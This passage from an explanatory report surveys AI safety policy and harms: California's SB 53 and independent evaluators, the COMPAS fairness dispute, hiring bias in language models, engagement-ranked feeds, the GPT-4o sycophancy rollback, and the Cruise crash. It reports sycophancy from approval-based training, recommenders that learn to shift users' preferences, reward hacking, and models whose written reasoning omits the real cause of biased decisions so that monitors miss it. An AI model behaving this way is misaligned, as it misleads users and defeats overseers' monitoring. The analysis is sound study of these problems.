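Industry groups had the opposite complaint. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, said the law would make developers spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms. It also warned that start-ups might prefer to build elsewhere, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz feared that the law would slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). Anthropic, however, supported the bill in its final stages.

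The objection about start-ups is weak, because few of them can afford 10²⁶ operations and the most demanding duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. Developers can also put the required information in the technical documents they already publish with new models. The risks looked less hypothetical after July 2026, and writing reports costs little compared with the extra monitoring that OpenAI has adopted since then. Duplication is a better argument about cost. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and companies could have to write several versions of the same report if the states' requirements drift apart. SB 53 could prevent some of this duplication by letting the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but no such rules exist.

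### Outside evaluators and the proposals of November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the law on outside evaluation in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR team's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

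This access is valuable because evaluators can examine models and records that never reach the public. Its main weakness is that the companies choose the evaluators, set the terms and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. Companies can also redact important material, as Anthropic did when it removed much of METR's reasoning about how far AI was speeding up its research. SB 53 could make promises of access somewhat firmer, since a company that writes them into its framework must keep them until it publishes a change and a justification.

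California has begun to build a system that relies less on the companies' choices. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. His executive order that month sped up both laws and asked experts to consider requiring frontier developers to host evaluators on site.

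Under the experts' recommendations, released on November 18, California would rely much less on companies' own rules than it does under SB 53, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and have verified procedures for shutting down models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the development and use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. All of these measures, including the audits Wiener first proposed in 2024, would require new legislation.

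## Bias: the COMPAS risk scores

The independent testing that California's experts recommend has a precedent in criminal justice. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Some US courts use its scores in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with defendants' later arrest records and concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. The developer, Northpointe, denied this, and the dispute became the most famous case in the study of algorithmic fairness.

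COMPAS uses a questionnaire and a person's criminal record to produce risk scores from 1 to 10. It has no goals and cannot deceive anyone. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the scores come from 137 questions, and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now called equivant), would not disclose its exact calculations. But the company says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items are not used to calculate the risk score. None of the questions is about race.

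### What ProPublica found in Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release, and matched them with criminal records. They then compared errors among 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

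ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into one "higher risk" category.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher | 805 | 349 |
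| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom COMPAS rated higher risk. For Black defendants, it was 805 out of 1,795, or about 45%. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk. False positives are more damaging from a defendant's point of view, and their rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, who benefited from false negatives much more often.

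In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the finding of racial bias because the positive predictive value, the share of people rated higher risk who did reoffend, was similar for Black and white defendants. Other critics of ProPublica showed that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the gap in false positives was even wider if only the "high" label counted as higher risk, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to get that label.

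### How both sides could be right

ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and calculated how many of them COMPAS had rated higher risk. Northpointe started with the people rated higher risk and calculated how many of them reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an equation connects the two results:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

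Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the tool correctly rates *Np*(1 − FNR) of them higher risk. For every correct higher-risk rating, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of these wrong ratings by *N*(1 − *p*), the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the equation.

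Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30% in two groups of 1,000 people whose base rates differ.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly rated higher risk | 350 | 280 |
| Wrongly rated higher risk | 233 | 187 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 31% |

A higher-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who do not reoffend are much more likely to be rated higher-risk in the first group. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a rating that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

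The equation explains only part of the gap. If COMPAS had missed 28% of white reoffenders, the same share as for Black reoffenders, with its PPV unchanged, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23%. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS rated a smaller share of white than Black reoffenders as higher risk.

Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the rate for white defendants, while keeping positive predictive value (PPV) at the white defendants' 59%, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it might sometimes be better to let PPV differ between the groups, for example by using a different cut-off for each.

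All these figures measure arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the base rates are skewed, and so is any judgment of fairness that relies on them.

### A theorem about risk scores

In the same debate, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions:

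- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. If reoffenders have an average score of *x* and everyone else has an average of *y*, then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so *p* must be the same too. The rearrangement fails only when *x* is 1, in which case *y* is 0 and every prediction is perfect.

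Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are produced.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that only calibration is a plausible requirement of fairness. He imagines assigning people at random to two rooms and giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. Half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. A program reads the labels and predicts the more likely side of each coin. In room A, its false positive rate is 30% and its false negative rate is 10%. In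 room B, both rates are 40%. Nobody has treated anyone unfairly, so unequal error rates alone cannot prove unfairness.

An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute replies that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas most machine learning systems assess a person using data about other people. Hedden accepts that his example is unlike COMPAS and that unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness. His argument is a good reason not to treat ProPublica's figures as conclusive, but it does not show that COMPAS is fair. Calibration also depends on which groups are compared. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

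### What the case suggests about advanced AI

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety disagree about how much cases like this teach about advanced systems. One possible lesson is that reasonable definitions of good behaviour can conflict. More capable systems would ease this conflict only if they predicted almost perfectly, and COMPAS was far from that. Given two random defendants, it ranked their risks correctly about 64% of the time. But the theorems are about scoring groups of people. They do not show that, for example, usefulness and willingness to shut down conflict in an AI agent, so Thornley needed separate theorems and assumptions for that. They still give a reason to check whether a system can meet several requirements at once before making all of them compulsory.

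When fairness requirements conflict, someone has to choose among them, and more data will not settle the choice. Chouldechova cites estimates that wrongly rating someone low risk is 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly rating someone high risk. Choosing such a ratio is a judgment about public safety and liberty. Northpointe made part of that judgment when it set its cut-offs, and Broward County accepted it by using the tool. This supports Critch's hope that fairness research would get computer scientists thinking about society as a whole. A more capable system would make the choice more consequential, but better predictions alone could not show which choice was right.

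Outside audits can also find problems that developers miss. A 2013 review cited by ProPublica looked at 19 risk tools used in the United States and found that most had been validated in only one or two US studies, often by their own developers. One of the reviewers found no substantial body of US research on racial bias in the scores. ProPublica filled part of this gap without seeing Northpointe's formula, and it published its data so that others could check them. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to examine how COMPAS treated Hispanic defendants.

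Publication also exposed a mistake by ProPublica. Its records ended on April 1, 2016, so only people assessed by April 1, 2014 could be followed for two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had correctly dropped people assessed later who did not reoffend, but had kept 998 who did. Northpointe had used the same data in its reply and missed the error. Correcting it lowers the base rates from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. PPV falls to 55% and 49%, respectively. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

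The audit is therefore good evidence for letting several outsiders examine the same data, which isn't possible with California's incident reports because they are confidential. But ProPublica could count thousands of outcomes over two years. Auditors looking for signs that a frontier model might cause a catastrophe can't use this method, because they need to find those signs before a catastrophe happens.

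A more basic objection is that COMPAS is a fixed scoring rule that judges can overrule. It does not act on its own, adapt to its auditors or resist correction, so we can learn nothing from the case about keeping control of a capable agent. It is less clear how much protection judges provide. Barenstein says the scores' influence on bail decisions is uncertain, but cites a study by Cowgill that found a noticeable effect at the points where a defendant's risk label changes.

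### Language models that screen job applicants

Language models are closer to advanced AI, because their developers do not write the rules by which the models judge people. Researchers can test them for hiring bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 24,024 such pairs to each of 14 models and asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

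The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted candidates with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. An earlier experiment with large US employers found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear preference. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in alignment training reversed the bias, but they did not test this, and GPT-3.5-turbo may not be representative of models from 2023.

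A model that passes a simple bias test may still be biased in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling models not to discriminate nearly eliminated bias in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

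Other details have the opposite effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six models gave women lower scores when job advertisements used "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, and that coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates. An employer therefore cannot infer even the direction of a model's bias from a test that uses different wording.

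Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of models with biased results and found no mention of race or gender, even when they looked more closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. A model can, without being deceptive, generate a plausible justification that leaves out what actually caused its decision. But a monitor that relies on written reasoning would still miss the bias, much as the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

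It also makes it harder to rely on people to overrule a model's mistakes. A recruiter could find every rejection reasonable and never notice a gap that appears only across thousands of decisions. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines the danger that the same applicants may be turned away repeatedly if many employers use models with similar biases. Courts may impose some of the checks that individual recruiters cannot. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims of discrimination against Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use.

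### Whether training removes less visible bias

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. In explicit prompts, they asked the model, for example, how far it agreed that "black" was related to "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Training cut the share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on the explicit prompts but raised it from 64.1% to 91.4% on the implicit ones, where 50% would mean no preference.

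Sun and colleagues then examined the internal activity of a smaller Llama model. After alignment training, the model represented "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts mainly as colours. They suggest that its safeguards were not triggered because it had not represented the words as referring to race. When they inserted activity associated with race, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

The 91.4% figure probably overstates bias against Black people. The trained 70B model's rate was 38.5% when the prompts used names associated with Black and white people instead of the ambiguous words, and 93.6% when the prompts stated that the words were colours. Much of the effect may therefore come from associations with the colour black.

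Dialect provides a test without that ambiguity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which found that models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect of a text implied their race. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to train this bias away using tweets with the same meaning in different dialects. Training reduced the bias for some traits when the model judged tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not consistently hold when the model compared them side by side.

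In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Enkrypt AI argue that alignment generally hides stereotypes instead of removing them. Their refusal figures give some support. Seven models refused 13.6% of the time when asked to link racial groups with negative descriptions, but only 3.4% of the time when the descriptions were positive. But their main scores fit the argument poorly. When the models did answer, they chose the stereotype 98% of the time in openly discriminatory decisions and about 82% of the time in the less obvious task of completing sentences. If training had mainly taught them to hide stereotypes, the first figure should have been lower.

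These experiments show that training against visible bias does not reliably remove less visible forms, though they do not show that it usually makes them worse. Likewise, training against other kinds of misbehaviour may improve scores on the behaviour developers can see without improving behaviour they have not tested.

Changing a model's internal activity may reduce bias more than giving it instructions. Karvonen and Marks measured how a model's average activity differed between groups, then shifted its activity along that difference to the midpoint while it assessed candidates. In four open models, this usually reduced the gap in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. It worked even when a college affiliation was the only hint of a candidate's race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. This method suppresses information about race, while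 the one Sun and colleagues used strengthens it, so a developer would need to know how a bias arises before choosing between them.

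## Recommender systems: ranking posts by engagement

A recommender system is the software that chooses what people see on a social network or video site. Unlike COMPAS, which scores a defendant and leaves the decision to a judge, it acts on its own scores and learns from how people respond. Most large social networks rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning likes, replies, viewing time and other reactions a company can record. Their feeds show on a huge scale what happens when a system optimizes a measurable stand-in for what people want.

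### How a feed puts posts in order

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, became the first major social network to publish its engagement formula. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Machine-learning models predict how likely a particular user is to react to a post in each of several ways. The system multiplies each probability, *p*, by a weight, *w*, and adds up the results:

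score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. X published a newer version of the code in 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, this version gathers a few thousand posts, makes about sixty predictions for each and shows the user 35. Social Media Today lists many of the weights, including 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 0.5 for a like, −43 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each second of predicted viewing time adds 0.004.

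Suppose a user follows a museum and a political commentator. The museum has posted about a new exhibition, and the user would be glad to see the post. The commentator has posted an insult to everyone who votes as the user does, and the user would rather not see it. The scores below use X's weights and invented predictions.

| Reaction | Weight | Museum: prediction | Museum: points | Commentator: prediction | Commentator: points |
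|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 10 seconds | 0.04 | 30 seconds | 0.12 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.2% | −0.09 |
| Total | | | 0.19 | | 0.44 |

The insult comes first because the user will probably stop to read it and may well argue. If the user didn't follow the commentator, X would multiply the score by 0.75, which still leaves 0.33. But "not interested" taps have a negative weight, so the museum would come first if the predicted chance of one on the insult rose from 0.2% to just over 0.8%. Narayanan welcomed the high weight that Twitter gave to such feedback in 2023 because it lets people improve their feeds, but giving it takes effort.

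### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system is trained to increase in place of what its designers want. It provides some information about what people like, since they do read and share things they like. But Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Reward hacking by Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot is an example of the same problem.

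Ranking by engagement goes wrong partly because a feed selects the highest-scoring posts. Engagement may match what users value fairly well across thousands of posts, but those with the highest scores are especially likely to have some other quality that makes people react, such as being infuriating. This would happen even if nobody tried to exploit the formula. People who want an audience also learn which posts rank highly and write more like them, which makes engagement a worse measure of what users value.

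Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports this kind of mismatch in a study of 715 X users. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed the users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in the users' feeds. X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. The users were also more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with.

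### An audit of Twitter's ranking

A feed may be full of angry posts because of the ranking or because the user chose to follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separated these explanations in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

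The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings of the newest tweets varied.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that Twitter selected were also more hostile to the other side (by 0.24 standard deviations), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). The ranked feed made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, since companies test their rankings partly on whether users come back.

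Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, then, engagement, the proxy, rose while users' satisfaction fell, as Goodhart's law would predict. But users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement was a tolerable guide to their preferences for other tweets.

An obvious remedy is to rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing, from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, the ten that person most wanted to see. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they left out tweets from the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in the ranking in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this side effect.

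The audit covered a single point in time, and its volunteers were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Its comparison may also understate the effect of ranking, because Twitter's past recommendations had already influenced whom people followed and what they wrote. The audit provides strong evidence about which tweets the ranking favoured, but little evidence about whether people's politics changed.

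### Experiments on political attitudes

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the usual feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent much less time on the platforms. Over three months, though, the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party). A companion study removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users and found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023).

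A later experiment on X did change how people felt about their political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues published it in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension reordered the feed as each participant opened it, so the researchers didn't need X's help. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

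The experiment had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feed unchanged for the first three. In one group, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. The participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. In another group, the extension added flagged posts, and feelings cooled by 2.5 points. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They measured these changes only the day after the experiment, so the effects may not have lasted.

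These results are compatible with Meta's because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted one kind of post, while Meta's experiment put the whole feed in chronological order. Facebook users then saw fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes may have offset one another. Meta had also made dozens of emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed around the election, so the comparison group wasn't seeing the usual ranking.

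The studies also measured different outcomes. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, and such feelings can fade. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, removing hostile posts reduced anger by about five points out of 100 in surveys placed within the feed, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in a later survey.

Another explanation is that turning a ranking off does not undo its earlier effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on current issues. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable,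 compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the ranking off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after the ranking was turned off. This helps explain why Meta's experiment, which only turned rankings off, found so little. The explanation is incomplete because people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users. The ranking also had no detectable effect on affective polarisation. So extremely hostile posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, but the choice between X's ranking and a chronological feed probably changes exposure to such posts too little to have a detectable effect.

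All these experiments changed the feeds of a few people while everyone else kept posting as before. The experiments could not measure what would happen if a platform changed every feed and writers no longer gained an audience by provoking people. That effect might be larger but is much harder to test.

### Systems that might change what users want

A recommender system can increase engagement by finding posts that suit its users or by changing the users so that they are easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at time *t* and the item the user chooses as lists of numbers, *u*ₜ and *x*ₜ. The value of the choice is the product *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ, which is high when the item matches the preferences. A system that maximises the total value over many steps can therefore benefit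 from changing *u*ₜ as well as from offering items that match it.

Suppose a user with varied interests clicks on five posts a day. If the system showed only conspiracy theories, the user would click on three a day for ten days, then develop a taste for them and click on nine a day. Over 30 days, the varied feed would get 150 clicks and the conspiracy feed 30 + 180 = 210. A system that maximized only today's clicks would keep the varied feed. The conspiracy feed has more total clicks only after day 15, so a system would switch to it only if it maximized clicks over a longer period than that. Hubinger and colleagues' grid agent faced a similar trade-off, but the recommender doesn't need a hidden goal or have to mislead anyone about what it is doing.

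Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to maximise a long-run total, pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender, which ignored the future, did the same to a lesser degree.

To judge whether such a shift was worrying, Carroll and colleagues used as a baseline the preferences that users would have developed if the system had shown them random posts, a rough substitute for having no recommender. They then measured how well each recommender's choices would have suited those baseline preferences. By this measure, the long-sighted system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system trained with a penalty for departing from the baseline. The penalised system still generated engagement. They also showed that a model trained on past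 clicks could predict the shifts almost as well as one given the exact workings of the simulated users, so a company might be able to check a recommender before releasing it.

However, the simulated users changed their preferences according to a model from earlier research. The experiment shows that a recommender can learn to exploit people whose preferences change in this way, but it does not show that real people's preferences do. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice.

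The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues comes closer, because a real feed changed whom people followed. But it does not show that the ranking had learned to cause those changes because they increased later engagement. X's published formula mainly adds up predicted reactions to each post, which makes it more like the short-sighted recommender. The worry grows as companies train systems for long-term engagement and the systems get better at predicting how people will change.

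### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

A failure at OpenAI is a direct test of whether lessons from feeds apply to language models. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On April 28, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version.

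OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

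OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Such user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were badly suited to catching a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings.

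This part of the mechanism is the same as in a feed. In both cases, a company used people's immediate reactions as a proxy for what was good for them, trained a system to increase those reactions, and treated the increase as a sign of success. Someone familiar with Milli and colleagues' results would have had good reason to distrust the user trial.

The two mechanisms otherwise differ. A feed selects among posts that other people wrote, and X's formula makes separate predictions for each user. OpenAI's training changed the model that writes the responses, so one mistake affected conversations with a very large number of people. The feedback was also only one of several reward signals, whereas predicted engagement is the core of X's score.

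The kind of feedback matters most. A reply to an infuriating post counts as engagement even if the user hates the post, but a thumbs-up usually signals approval. That makes it closer to the stated preferences that Milli and colleagues tried as a remedy, which had a weakness in their simulated feeds because people asked for fewer posts from their opponents. Optimising for approval tends to produce agreement rather than the provocation that optimising for reactions tends to produce. Feed research was therefore a useful warning about optimising for a proxy, but anyone who expected ChatGPT to fail by making people angry at it would have looked for the wrong problem.

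In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But by Carroll and colleagues' argument, a model trained directly to maximise satisfaction over months could benefit from making its users easier to satisfy. Using long-term satisfaction to check a finished model would create less of this incentive than using it as a reward. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, neither of which requires a perfect measure.

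### Sycophancy and its effects by 2026

Later research suggests that user ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Every version with further training dropped answers because the user objected, while models that had only learned to predict text rarely did. When the user suggested a specific alternative, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

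The further training starts with examples of good responses, before any training on people's preferences. If giving way appears in that first stage, removing thumbs-up data would not be enough to prevent it. Yao and colleagues also found a second form of sycophancy with a different origin, so a single fix is unlikely to work for both.

Greater capability does not reliably solve the problem either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in early tests by Perez and colleagues, larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. A more capable model may be able to produce the right answer more often, but it can also be better at predicting which answer the user wants.

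Sycophancy can also affect what users believe and do. *SWAY* (2026), which proposes a way to measure sycophancy, cites research in which sycophantic models made people more confident in their views without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people who had discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair it. One possible reason is that this model was less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view.

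The participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's responses more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Twitter's users could report that they didn't want the political tweets its ranking selected, but asking these participants which model they preferred would have favoured the one that gave worse advice. Developers would have to separately measure the chatbot's effects on users' lives and on people who never used it.

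Evidence about the most serious harm is harder to interpret. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that Moore and colleagues found high rates of sycophantic messages in chat logs from people who had suffered psychological harm. This is a reason for concern, but logs from harmed users alone cannot show whether the flattery caused the harm or whether people already in distress prompted more of it. Separating the two would require a comparison with similar people who used the same chatbots without being harmed.

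## Self-driving cars: the Cruise crash, test miles and safety cases

Investigators can often work out why a self-driving car crashed, because it records its sensor readings and its software's outputs many times a second, whereas chat logs alone rarely show whether a chatbot caused someone's distress. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

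Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to study the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to study what Cruise had told officials. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) merged the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

### How the car lost track of a pedestrian

The taxi had no passengers. It and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their light turned green.

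| Seconds before or after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the far crosswalk against the signal and starts to cross the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends commands to steer and brake |
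| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again and drags her about 20 feet |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

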